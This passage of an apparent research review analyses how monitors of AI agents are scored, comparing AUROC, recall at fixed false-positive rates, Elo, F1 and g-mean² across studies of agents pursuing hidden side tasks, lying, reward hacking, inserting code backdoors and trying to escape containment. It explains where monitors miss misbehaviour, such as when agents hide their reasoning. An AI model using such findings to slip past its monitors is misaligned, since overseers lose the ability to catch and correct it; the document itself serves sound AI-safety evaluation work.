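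Counting by case makes a 5% limit much stricter. If false alarms on different attempts were independent, flagging 5% of safe attempts would raise a false alarm in 40% of cases with ten safe attempts:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

To keep the rate for such cases at 5%, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of safe attempts. If scores for safe and unsafe attempts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 would then give a recall of about 29% per unsafe attempt. The change of unit therefore explains much of the contrast, but not a recall of zero. The threshold was also stricter than intended, since it produced no false alarms in 75 cases. With only 38 positive cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%.

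It is fairer to calculate both the AUROC and the detection rate over whole cases. On that basis, a related monitor that read the activations at only the last token (the last piece of text) before the agent acted had an AUROC of 0.80 and detected 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. That detection rate is still poor, but a reader would not have expected as much from an AUROC of 0.80.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper dependence on the threshold in *AgentDecept*. To detect agents that gave users false accounts of their work, they replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to its activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs with false accounts. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A broader detector, which also covered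 omissions and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 18% at the 1% threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate recall by run but set the false-positive rate by turn (one step of an agent's work), and runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. The threshold that gives perfect recall flags 5% of neutral turns, so it could raise false alarms on far more than 5% of honest runs.

By contrast, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that did well on both measures. It had to distinguish a model that lied when it denied having a certain hidden goal from one whose denial was true. Its AUROC was 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

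An AUROC that high leaves little room for poor recall. At false-positive rates below α, recall cannot exceed its value at α, and above α it cannot exceed 1. So AUROC is at most α × recall + (1 − α), which rearranges to

$$\text{recall} \geq 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.995, its recall at a 3% false-positive rate must be at least 83%, whatever the distribution of scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same AUROC guarantees a recall of only 50%, and with an AUROC of 0.99 recall could be zero.

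Hollinsworth and colleagues plot the shortfall of AUROC from 1 on a logarithmic scale in one of their charts, which makes differences near the top of the range easier to see. In a test of whether agents were pursuing hidden side tasks, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. Although the difference is only 0.01, the probe ranked 1.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.3% for the text monitor.

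### The same AUROC with four times the false alarms

Two language models with almost the same AUROC can also create very different workloads for reviewers. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same monitoring prompt and used the prompt's rule, which flags a run if the monitor flags any step.

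On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, Llama and Claude had nearly the same AUROC (0.930 and 0.934) and flagged similar shares of hijacked runs (90% and 88%). But Llama also flagged 17.3% of honest runs, compared with 3.8% for Claude. If 2% of all runs were hijacked, about one in ten of Llama's flags would be correct, compared with about one in three of Claude's.

The rule puts the two monitors at different points on their ROC curves, so some of the gap reflects the choice of threshold. An operator could raise Llama's threshold to reduce false alarms, which would also reduce recall, but couldn't tell from AUROC that this adjustment is necessary. The two AUROCs also come from different kinds of score, a probability for Llama and a count of suspicious steps for Claude, so the near-tie is less exact than it looks.

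Claude's advantage did not carry over to AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. Claude flagged 31.3% of honest runs there, with an AUROC of 0.817, while Llama flagged 22.1%, with an AUROC of 0.856. One reason may be that a Llama model generated AgentDrift, so the text may have been familiar to the Llama monitor. A false-positive rate measured on one set of honest runs is therefore a weak guide to the rate on another.

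### When AUROC is the better measure

AUROC needs no threshold, so it suits research into whether a signal exists at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for this reason, to measure how well a model's internal states separate lies from truthful answers. The paper notes that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, and leaves that for later work.

AUROC can also help show why a monitor is failing. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hijacked agents in four areas of work, then tested it on banking, which it had not seen. With the threshold carried over from training, recall was only 34.5%, but AUROC was 0.917. The classifier still ranked banking runs well, so resetting the threshold might have recovered much of the lost recall. In another test, several classifiers trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. Changing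 the threshold could not have fixed these classifiers, because their rankings were no better than chance. Recall at the old threshold would not have distinguished this problem from the one on banking.

AUROC is usually less noisy too, because it uses every score, while recall at a low false-positive rate depends heavily on the few honest runs that score highest. In the bell-curve model, for example, with a separation of 2 and equal numbers of honest and misbehaving runs, estimating the separation from recall at a 5% false-positive rate takes about twice as many runs as estimating it from AUROC with the same precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, it takes about five times as many.

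In Abbasi and colleagues' results, Claude's AUROC on AgentDojo has a 95% confidence interval of 0.915 to 0.952. The share of its flags that would be correct at 2% prevalence has a much wider interval, 20% to 59%, because that estimate depends on only about 15 false alarms in 392 honest runs. A researcher with a few hundred transcripts may be able to tell which of two monitors has the higher AUROC, but not whether either would be usable.

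That lower noise does not help an operator who needs to know how many misbehaving runs the monitor will miss. Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also mean picking the one that catches less, as with the warnings in the Ben-Levi experiment and the monitor retrained for a 10% limit in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with results at a fixed threshold and a stated prevalence. Of the eleven evaluations of similar detectors they reviewed, only four gave a measure that did not depend on a threshold. Most of the others reported a single operating point, so readers could not tell how the detector would perform with a different limit on false alarms.

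None of these studies measures how AUROC and recall change as the monitored model becomes more capable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not vary the capability gap, and its tasks are too different from one another to stand in for levels of capability. Ben-Levi and colleagues vary only the monitor, and their six monitors differ in more than capability because they come from several model families. Their results show that the two metrics can rank monitors differently, but not which metric would fall faster if a stronger agent replaced Claude Opus 4.6.

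## How fast does detection fall in experiments that vary both models?

METR and Engels et al. both tested many pairings of monitor and monitored model, so their experiments come closest to showing how detection changes with the capability gap. In most of their tests, monitors did worse as the monitored model became more capable. It is harder to tell how fast they got worse, because the headline numbers depend both on whether the monitored model can carry out its hidden task and on whether the monitor notices. When Engels et al. separated these two factors in a coding game, stronger models completed the hidden task more often, but monitors were no more likely to miss it when they did.

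### METR's side-task experiment

METR combined six main tasks with nine side tasks. The main tasks would take a skilled person between two minutes and several hours, and the side tasks between ten seconds and two hours. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and several served as both agents and monitors.

METR's main measure is percent uncaught, the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor does not flag the run. METR sets every threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, so a monitor cannot improve its result by flagging more honest runs. Percent uncaught was higher for agents with longer time horizons and lower for monitors with longer ones. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, percent uncaught also rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's. The pattern was less clear when the monitors could see the reasoning, and METR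 had less data for that condition.

METR acknowledges that hiding agents' reasoning from the monitor puts older agents at a disadvantage. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have no separate reasoning stage, so any planning they do appears in text the monitor reads, and they often mention the side task there. Newer agents can plan in their hidden reasoning. Part of the trend may therefore come from hidden reasoning rather than from a wider gap in general ability.

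The corrected catch rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 give this some support. Monitors caught GPT-5, the most capable agent in the experiment, 20 percentage points less often than Claude when reasoning was hidden, but slightly more often when it was visible. The comparison is rough because the two agents' figures come from different sets of runs and monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning.

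The last two columns of the table below are calculated rather than measured. They give the values other metrics would have if suspicion scores followed two bell curves of equal width. These values are approximate because each catch rate is an average over many monitors.

| Agent | Reasoning | Catch rate at 5% FPR | Implied AUROC | Implied recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Hidden | 52% | 0.88 | 26% |
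| GPT-5 (high) | Visible | 80% | 0.96 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hidden | 72% | 0.94 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Visible | 78% | 0.96 | 54% |

With reasoning hidden, the agents differ by 20 points in catch rate but only 0.06 in AUROC. Even when doubled to allow for AUROC's narrower range, the AUROC difference is about 12 points.

METR has corrected these catch rates twice. It first reported that monitors caught GPT-5 in 39% of runs with reasoning hidden and 92% with it visible. About a week later it changed the figures to 30% and 88%, and in July 2026 to 52% and 80%. The July correction cut the apparent benefit of visible reasoning from 58 points to 28, although the summary at the top of METR's post still gives it as over 50. With reasoning hidden, detection now falls by 20 points between Claude and GPT-5, rather than 50. METR's list of corrections does not mention any change to the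 result for the horizon ratio.

METR also averages the catch rates over monitors of very different ability, so the rates do not correspond to any particular capability gap. GPT-5 caught nearly every completed run of the longer and more obvious side tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo gave a suspicion score of 0 to a run in which the agent openly downloaded and ran a vulnerability scanner.

Some monitors failed because a transcript was too long for their context window. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this way on 23% of runs and DeepSeek R1 on 8.7%, and METR recorded a suspicion score of 0 each time. A monitor that cannot read 23% of misbehaving runs cannot have a recall above 77%. Most of these errors involved transcripts that included reasoning, which is one reason the trend for those transcripts is hard to interpret. METR plans to split long transcripts into pieces, which could raise these monitors' recall without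 making the underlying models more capable.

All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. METR reused the same test in a May 2026 risk report. Every agent did worse with its reasoning turned on, because monitors caught mentions of the hidden task.

### A straight line in Elo is a curve in probability

Engels and colleagues score their games by how often the monitor wins, then convert the win rates into Elo ratings with the standard formula. If D is the monitored model's lead in Elo points, the odds against the monitor are 10^(D/400) to 1, so each additional 400 points of lead multiplies those odds by ten.

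| Monitored model's lead | Odds against the monitor | Monitor wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 1% |

The first 200 points cost the monitor 26 percentage points and the next 200 cost it 15. The following 400 cost only 8, because the monitor has so little left to lose. If P is the monitor's chance of winning, the slope of the curve is

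$$\frac{dP}{dD} = -\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,P(1-P)$$

The monitor's win rate, P, falls fastest when the two sides are evenly matched, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. If the slope at that point stayed constant, widening the gap by 100 Elo points would lower the win rate by about 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives a drop of about 5 percentage points when the monitor is already 400 Elo points behind.

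A developer is likely to start with a monitor that is ahead. Under the formula, the monitor wins 91% of the time with a 400-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead. It wins 50% when the lead is gone, which is lower than the 61% predicted by extending the earlier decline in a straight line. When the monitor is 200 points behind, it wins 24%. Extending the drop from 50% to 24% in a straight line would put its win rate at zero once it is 385 points behind, but the formula gives about 10%.

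The formula can also convert METR's catch rates into Elo, if catching a run counts as a win for the monitor. A catch rate of 52% corresponds to a 14-point lead for the monitor, and 80% to a 241-point lead. Access to GPT-5's reasoning therefore adds 227 points to the average monitor's lead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise from 72% to 78% adds 56 points.

### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues used 14 models with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, and gave each model one rating as a monitor and another as a monitored model. They ran four games:

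- **Mafia.** One model secretly plays a Mafia member among five villagers, who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers act as the monitors.
- **Debate.** Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and the monitor judges which answer is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** A model alters a program so that it still passes the standard tests but gives a wrong answer to one particular input. The monitor decides whether the program contains such a backdoor.
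- **Wargames.** In a simulated AI company, one model tries to break out of containment while the monitor tries to keep it in. A third model narrates the consequences.

The games differ in how much each side gains from greater general capability.

| Game | Monitored model's rating as capability rises | Monitor's rating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Stays roughly flat | Rises |
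| Backdoor Code | Rises faster, from a lower start | Rises |
| Wargames | Rises | Rises faster |

On the straight parts of these lines, the monitored model's lead in the game is

$$D = D_0 + a\,x - c\,y$$

where D₀ is the lead at the start, x and y are the Arena points gained by the monitored model and the monitor, and a and c are their slopes. Suppose the two sides start level and the monitored model then gains 400 Arena points while the monitor stays the same. If a is ½, the monitor's win rate falls from 50% to 24%. If a is 1, it falls to 9%, and if a is 2, it falls to 1%.

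In the formula, the decline also depends on how researchers widen the gap. The monitor loses *a* points in the game for each Arena point added to the monitored model, and *c* points for each Arena point taken away from the monitor. In Debate, *a* is close to zero, so an experiment that varied only the debaters would find almost no decline, while one that varied only the judges would find a clear decline. The experiment by Ben-Levi and colleagues kept the agent fixed and varied the monitor, which corresponds to measuring *c*.

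The gap is also not always enough to predict the result when both models improve. If each gains 100 Arena points, the gap stays the same, but D changes by 100 × (a − c). This change favours the monitor in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it favours the monitored model, which starts with a lower rating but catches up. A company could therefore upgrade its monitor in step with its agents, keep the same gap, and still see detection get worse.

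The flat line in Debate may be related to the game's rules. A more capable model presumably argues better for both the true answer and the false one, so its extra skill doesn't necessarily mislead the judge. An agent doing a hidden task has no equally capable opponent pointing out what it is doing, so the Debate result may not apply there.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed if the monitored model were 400 Arena points ahead, with results ranging from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate. These figures are for a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one, and oversight succeeds only if every step succeeds. The researchers choose the number of steps that gives the highest success rate, and one step is an option, so a single monitor would do no better under the same fitted lines. The estimates are extrapolations, because the models in the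 experiment span only 274 points and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue beyond that range.

The judge's estimated 51.7% success rate in Debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. The rate for Wargames is much lower, at 9.4%, but Engels and colleagues point out that random players would almost never win the games other than Debate, so a low win rate there can still represent some skill. Elo counts wins in Debate and in the other games alike, so ratings from different games are a poor guide to how well a monitor detects misbehaviour.

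### False alarms are free in the backdoor game

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to ordinary monitoring, because the monitor reads finished work and decides whether to flag it. Engels and colleagues used 225 competition-level programming problems, had each monitor judge every altered program five times, and took the majority verdict. The monitor is instructed to let legitimate code through, but every program it receives has a backdoor, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

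Suppose one monitor catches 90% of backdoors but flags half of all honest programs, while another catches 80% and flags 1% of honest programs. If every altered program contains a working backdoor, the first monitor's Elo rating in the game is 141 points higher. In the bell-curve model, though, its separation is 1.3, compared with 3.2 for the second. An operator would almost certainly prefer the second, because the first would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

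The rise in monitors' ratings with capability could therefore mean that more capable monitors are better at distinguishing backdoored programs from honest ones, or only that they are more likely to call any program corrupt. Running the same monitors on unaltered programs would show which explanation is right, and would let the researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as METR does.

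In Mafia, false alarms hurt the villagers, because voting out one of their own brings the Mafia player closer to winning. Villagers gain nothing by becoming more suspicious without becoming more accurate. But the win rate also depends on persuading other players and surviving the night, so it cannot be converted into recall.

### Completing the task and going unnoticed

Let s be the share of runs in which the monitored model completes its hidden task, and r the monitor's recall on those runs. Percent uncaught is then

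$$\text{percent uncaught} = s\,(1-r)$$

In Backdoor Code, the monitor wins whenever the monitored model fails to produce a working backdoor, so its win rate is 1 − s(1 − r). Both numbers get worse for the monitor when s rises, even if r does not change.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of working backdoors, whichever model writes them. If a weak model produces a working backdoor for 20% of problems, the monitor wins 96% of the time. If a stronger model does so for 60%, the monitor wins 88%. The stronger model's Elo rating would be 206 points higher, even though the monitor catches the same share of its working backdoors.

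Engels and colleagues found this pattern. Monitored models with higher general ratings produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past the monitor. The models' ratings in this game therefore rose mainly because more of their code worked. Detection would appear to fall steeply as the monitored model improved if the same data were plotted in Elo, but would look roughly flat if they were plotted as recall on working backdoors.

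This evidence covers a narrow range of models, most released before 2025, and a more capable model might write backdoors that are harder to notice. Extending the Elo line would be a poor way to predict when that might happen, because the share of problems with a working backdoor, s, cannot exceed 100%. Once s stops rising, any further decline has to come from lower recall.

GPT-5 is close to that limit in METR's experiment. It fails the side task in 9% of runs, so s is about 91%. METR calculates catch rates only for completed side tasks, and the average monitor misses 48% of these when reasoning is hidden. Multiplying s by this miss rate gives a percent uncaught of roughly 44%. If GPT-5 completed every side task and monitors missed the same share, the figure would rise only to 48%.

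For weaker agents, s can account for much more of the result. An agent that completed half its side tasks and was just as hard to catch as GPT-5 would have a percent uncaught of 24%. GPT-5's figure is nearly double that, even though the monitor would be equally able to notice a completed task by either agent. Refusals have a similar effect. o3-pro often declines some of the side tasks, which lowers its percent uncaught even if the monitor is no better at catching it. METR therefore also shows results for completed side tasks alone.

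Those results also have a weakness, because agents of different ability complete different tasks. Suppose a weak agent completes only short side tasks and a monitor catches 40% of them. A stronger agent completes short and long tasks in equal numbers, and the monitor catches 30% of its short ones and 95% of its long ones. The monitor's recall on completed tasks rises from 40% to about 63%, even though it catches a smaller share of the short tasks, the only kind both agents completed. This effect could also have hidden a decline in the backdoor game if weaker models managed working backdoors only in certain kinds of program. Comparing agents on one side task at a time avoids the problem but requires many more runs than METR has so far.

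Other evidence suggests that detection itself gets harder. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes an experiment with eight models trained to exploit loopholes in the grading of maths problems. The researchers first tested which responses used a loophole, so failed attempts did not count in the monitor's favour. Monitors read the models' reasoning, and stronger models were still harder to catch, which the paper attributes to the higher quality of their reasoning. It reports F1, a score that depends on both recall and false alarms, so the fall could reflect a change in either or both.

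Percent uncaught is a reasonable measure of risk, because an agent that cannot complete a harmful task does less damage than one that can. But it is a poor measure of how quickly monitors get worse at detecting misbehaviour, since it can rise while recall stays the same. It also leaves out failed attempts that the monitor flags, which an operator would want to know about.

### How the horizontal axis changes the slope

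In the Elo figures, the apparent slope depends greatly on the scale used for the capability gap. Between equal ratings and a 200-point lead for the monitored model, the odds against the monitor rise from 1 to 3.2 and its win rate falls by 26 percentage points. If the gap is plotted as odds, that is a fall of 12 points per unit. Between leads of 400 and 800 points, the odds rise from 10 to 100 and the win rate falls by 8 points, or 0.09 per unit. The early decline therefore looks about 130 times as steep as the later one on this axis.

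On an Elo axis, which is a logarithm of the odds, the early decline is only about six times as steep. The line is straight if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate, although the monitor wins and loses the same games in all three charts.

As with the odds, a decline in detection that is steady when METR's horizon ratio is plotted on a logarithmic axis appears to level off on a linear one. The logarithmic axis is usually more useful to a developer who plans to keep the same monitor. If agents' time horizons double at a steady rate, equal distances on that axis represent equal periods of time, so the chart shows how much detection the developer can expect to lose each year.

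Plotting model size on a logarithmic axis does not straighten every curve. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* tested monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Larger monitors did better, but the largest improved little on the middle one given how much bigger it was. Even on a logarithmic axis, the step from 14 to 72 billion is more than twice as wide as the step from 7 to 14 billion, so the scale does not easily explain the small gain. This suggests that adding parameters to a monitor may bring diminishing returns.

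Errors in measuring capability can also make a decline look gentler than it is. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original time-horizon tests had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. If the horizons are uncertain, so are the ratios, and random errors along the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. For a straight-line fit with independent errors, the fitted slope is on average

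$$\text{fitted slope} \approx \text{true slope} \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where σₓ is the spread of the true values and σₑ the typical size of the errors. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of two doublings and the errors a standard deviation of one, the slope would come out 20% too shallow. Noise in METR's thresholds adds uncertainty on the vertical axis as well.

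METR has since added more long tasks, but its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. Once a model succeeds at almost every task, its time horizon could be anywhere above the length of the longest tasks. An experiment with the newest agents could still measure how often a given monitor catches them, but could not place them accurately on a horizon-ratio axis until METR has longer tasks.

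## What do scores that merge hits and false alarms hide?

Many studies of monitors report a single number that rises with catches and falls with false alarms, usually F1 or g-mean², instead of AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate. (METR's percent uncaught is also a merged number, but it combines task completion with detection.) Two monitors with the same merged score can leave reviewers with very different workloads. F1 can also change when the monitored model's behaviour changes, even if the monitor is as good as before.

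### F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value of either pulls it down:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the toy example, a threshold of 50 flags four runs, three of them misbehaving. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67.

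Precision depends on prevalence, because a larger pool of honest runs produces more false alarms for the same number of catches. With prevalence p, recall R and false-positive rate F, the formula becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2pR}{p + pR + (1-p)F}$$

The next table applies it to a monitor that catches 99% of misbehaving runs and flags 1% of honest ones.

| Prevalence | Share of flags that are correct | F1 |
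|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.17 |

The monitor is equally good in every row. The fall in F1 still reflects a real burden, because at a prevalence of 0.1% reviewers would open about ten false alarms for each real case. An operator who knew the prevalence among its own agents could learn something from F1 calculated at that rate, but published F1 values usually reflect the prevalence in the test set.

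F1 also ignores honest runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags every run has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence. This would be 0.77 at the 63% prevalence in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues.

This is a serious problem for anyone plotting detection against the capability gap, because models of different ability may misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaving runs and flags 5% of honest ones, whichever model it monitors. If a weak model misbehaves in 10% of runs and a stronger one in 40%, F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.85. If recall on the stronger model were only 65%, F1 would still rise to 0.75, and the chart would show an improvement even though detection had worsened. If the stronger model misbehaved less often than the weak one, F1 would exaggerate any decline in detection.

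### Larger monitors and stronger reward hackers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, larger monitors had higher F1 scores on all eight models trained in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Four of the models had a loophole in the question to exploit, and four had one in the grader. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. F1 fell as the monitored models became stronger.

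Some of that fall could come from how the researchers built the test. They kept only responses that earned full marks, taking the hacked ones from a model trained with the loophole and the honest ones from a model trained without it. A stronger model trained without the loophole should solve more problems properly and so contribute more honest responses, which lowers the prevalence of hacking unless the researchers balanced the two groups. If a monitor has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a drop in prevalence from 70% to 40% lowers F1 from 0.71 to 0.63, even though the monitor separates the groups equally well.

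The paper attributes the fall to the better reasoning of stronger models, which may still be the main cause. Recall and the false-positive rate for each model would show how much of the fall better reasoning explains.

The monitors in this experiment also wrote a short analysis ending in one of three verdicts (genuine, hacking or unclear) rather than giving a suspicion score. Without a score, the researchers had no threshold to adjust, so they could not compare the three monitor sizes at the same false-positive rate. A larger monitor may have had a higher F1 because it caught more hacks, raised fewer false alarms, or both.

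In another of the paper's tests, on a 3-billion-parameter model, the 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at an F1 of about 0.7 on maths. A monitor could get that score by catching 54% of hacks with no false alarms, or by catching every hack but being wrong in 46% of its flags. On coding problems, a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1, which is easier to interpret because recall, precision or both must have been below 10%.

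The paper notes that the monitored models were much smaller than the largest monitor. For that monitor, the experiment therefore shows detection getting worse as its capability advantage shrinks, but doesn't test monitored models more capable than the monitor.

### What g-mean² fixes

The score g-mean² is recall multiplied by specificity, the share of honest runs that the monitor leaves unflagged:

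$$\text{g-mean}^2 = R\,(1-F)$$

Its name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of this product. Several recent papers take the metric from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who used it to measure monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, and calls for a test that can compare agents as well as monitors. F1 is poorly suited to comparing agents because it depends on how often the behaviour occurs, which differs between agents.

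G-mean² does not depend on prevalence, because neither rate does. The monitor in the table above would score 0.98 in every row. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero and one that flags nothing has a recall of zero, so both score 0. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) explains that the score is high only when the monitor both catches the behaviour and avoids false positives.

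### Fifty times the false alarms for the same score

However, g-mean² gives almost no credit for a very low false-positive rate. Suppose a loose monitor catches 80% of misbehaving runs and flags 5% of honest ones, while a strict monitor catches 76% and flags 0.1%. Both score 0.76:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.760 \qquad\qquad 0.76 \times 0.999 = 0.759$$

In 10,000 runs, 10 of them misbehaving, the loose monitor catches eight of the 10 and raises about 500 false alarms. The strict monitor catches seven or eight and raises about 10 false alarms. In the bell-curve model, the strict monitor has far better separation, 3.8 against 2.5. If the operator raised the loose monitor's threshold until it flagged only 0.1% of honest runs, its recall would drop to 27%.

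Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to zero can raise g-mean² by at most 0.05, however much review work it saves. The metric gives a percentage point of false-positive rate about the same weight as a percentage point of recall. That is reasonable only if honest and misbehaving runs are about equally common, or if missing a misbehaving run is far worse than raising a false alarm.

In the AgentDojo test by Abbasi and colleagues, Llama and Claude had almost identical AUROCs, but Llama flagged far more honest runs. Their g-mean² values would be 0.74 and 0.85. At a prevalence of 2%, their F1 values would be 0.17 and 0.47. The F1 gap is much wider because F1 at that prevalence accounts for how many honest runs there are.

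A researcher who chooses the threshold that maximises g-mean² would also end up with many false alarms. When scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is halfway between the two means, where recall equals specificity. The highest possible score is then

$$\text{g-mean}^2_{\max} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

The following illustration uses the same separations as before.

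| Separation d | Highest g-mean² | FPR at that threshold | g-mean² at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 2% | 0.94 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.87 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16% | 0.61 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 31% | 0.25 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.05 | 1% |

As separation falls from 4 to 2, the highest g-mean² drops by 0.25, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate drops by 58 percentage points. The decline in g-mean² looks gentler partly because the threshold that maximizes it shifts as the monitor gets worse, which preserves some recall but produces more false alarms. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers could not accept those extra alarms.

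Holding the false-positive rate at 5% removes this freedom. The score is then 0.95 times recall, so it carries the same information as recall at that rate. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* comes close to this by setting a separate threshold for each monitored model at a 5% false-positive rate on one set of honest runs, then measuring specificity on another set. Specificity can differ slightly from 95%, but large differences in the score must come from recall. The result still doesn't directly measure performance at false-positive rates of 1% or 0.1%.

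The score for guessing also depends on the threshold. A monitor that flags runs by tossing a coin has a g-mean² of 0.25, while one that flags a random 5% of runs has 0.05. A monitor with 25% recall at a 5% false-positive rate is five times as likely to flag a misbehaving run as an honest one, but it scores 0.24, slightly lower than the coin toss.

### When nobody knows which runs are positive

In many tests that use g-mean², researchers change a model's prompt, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced the model. When the model gives the hinted answer, the researchers cannot be sure that the hint was the cause, because the model might have given the same answer anyway.

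The usual solution is to estimate the smallest share of those answers that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model chooses a certain answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 40 of every 60 such answers, or two thirds. *Value Leakage* (2026) writes the adjusted recall as

$$\text{adjusted recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{share of these answers flagged}}{\text{smallest share the hint must have caused}}\right)$$

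A monitor that flags two thirds of the hinted answers therefore scores 100% on recall. But if the hint had influenced all of them, the monitor would have missed a third.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) criticises the metric on these grounds. It shows that the adjusted figure is an upper bound on the monitor's recall for answers the hint caused. The two are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, but otherwise some uncertainty about recall can remain even with unlimited samples. The paper proposes a second score that uses the lower bound, so researchers can check whether an apparent improvement also appears in that score. Even a rise in both scores would not prove that recall on the caused answers had improved.

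This adjustment also makes the metric depend on the model's behaviour, which it was supposed to be independent of. If the model in the example gave the hinted answer 40% of the time without the hint, the monitor would need to flag only a third of the answers to get a perfect score. A more capable model may respond differently to hints, so adjusted recall could change even if the monitor flagged the same share of the model's answers.

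For these tests, researchers also measure specificity with and without the hint. False alarms are easier to avoid when the hint is absent, so a good result on those cases could hide a poor one on cases with the hint. In *Value Leakage*, both specificities are at or near 1 for every model, and differences in g-mean² come mainly from adjusted recall, so a reader would learn about as much from adjusted recall alone.

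*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gives a contrasting case. Researchers nudged models towards certain behaviour, either explicitly or implicitly, in three settings. Monitors detected the influence more often when the nudge was explicit, by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points, but g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. The monitors left at least 97% of responses unflagged when there had been no nudge, so most of the shortfall must come from false alarms on responses where a nudge was present but had not changed the behaviour. In the second setting, the monitor caught more cases and raised more false alarms, but someone who saw only g-mean² would miss both changes.

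### OpenAI's scaling experiments

OpenAI's study covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and includes two experiments on how much a monitor gains from extra computation. In one, many monitors read the output of the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. The researchers varied each monitor's reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning it produces before answering. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when given more time.

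The other experiment used o4-mini as the agent and varied whether the monitor saw only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. Extra reasoning by the monitor raised the score faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. OpenAI concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning may be a better way to oversee stronger agents with weaker monitors.

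Both results suggest that a developer who cannot use its strongest model as a monitor can make up some of the difference by letting a weaker one think for longer. But each comparison holds the agent fixed, as in the experiment by Ben-Levi and colleagues. The slopes therefore measure how much a monitor gains from more capability or more thought, but not how much detection it loses when the agent improves.

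A higher g-mean² also does not show what the extra thinking improved. Suppose a monitor starts with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, which gives 0.72. It could reach 0.80 by catching every misbehaving run at the same false-positive rate, or by keeping its recall and cutting the false-positive rate to 11%. An operator with too few reviewers would much prefer the second. In either case, the score does not show whether the monitor would be usable at a false-positive rate of 1%. It could also understate the benefit of extra thinking. If extra thinking raised separation from 2 to 3, the highest g-mean² would rise by 0.16, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate would double from 37% to 75%.

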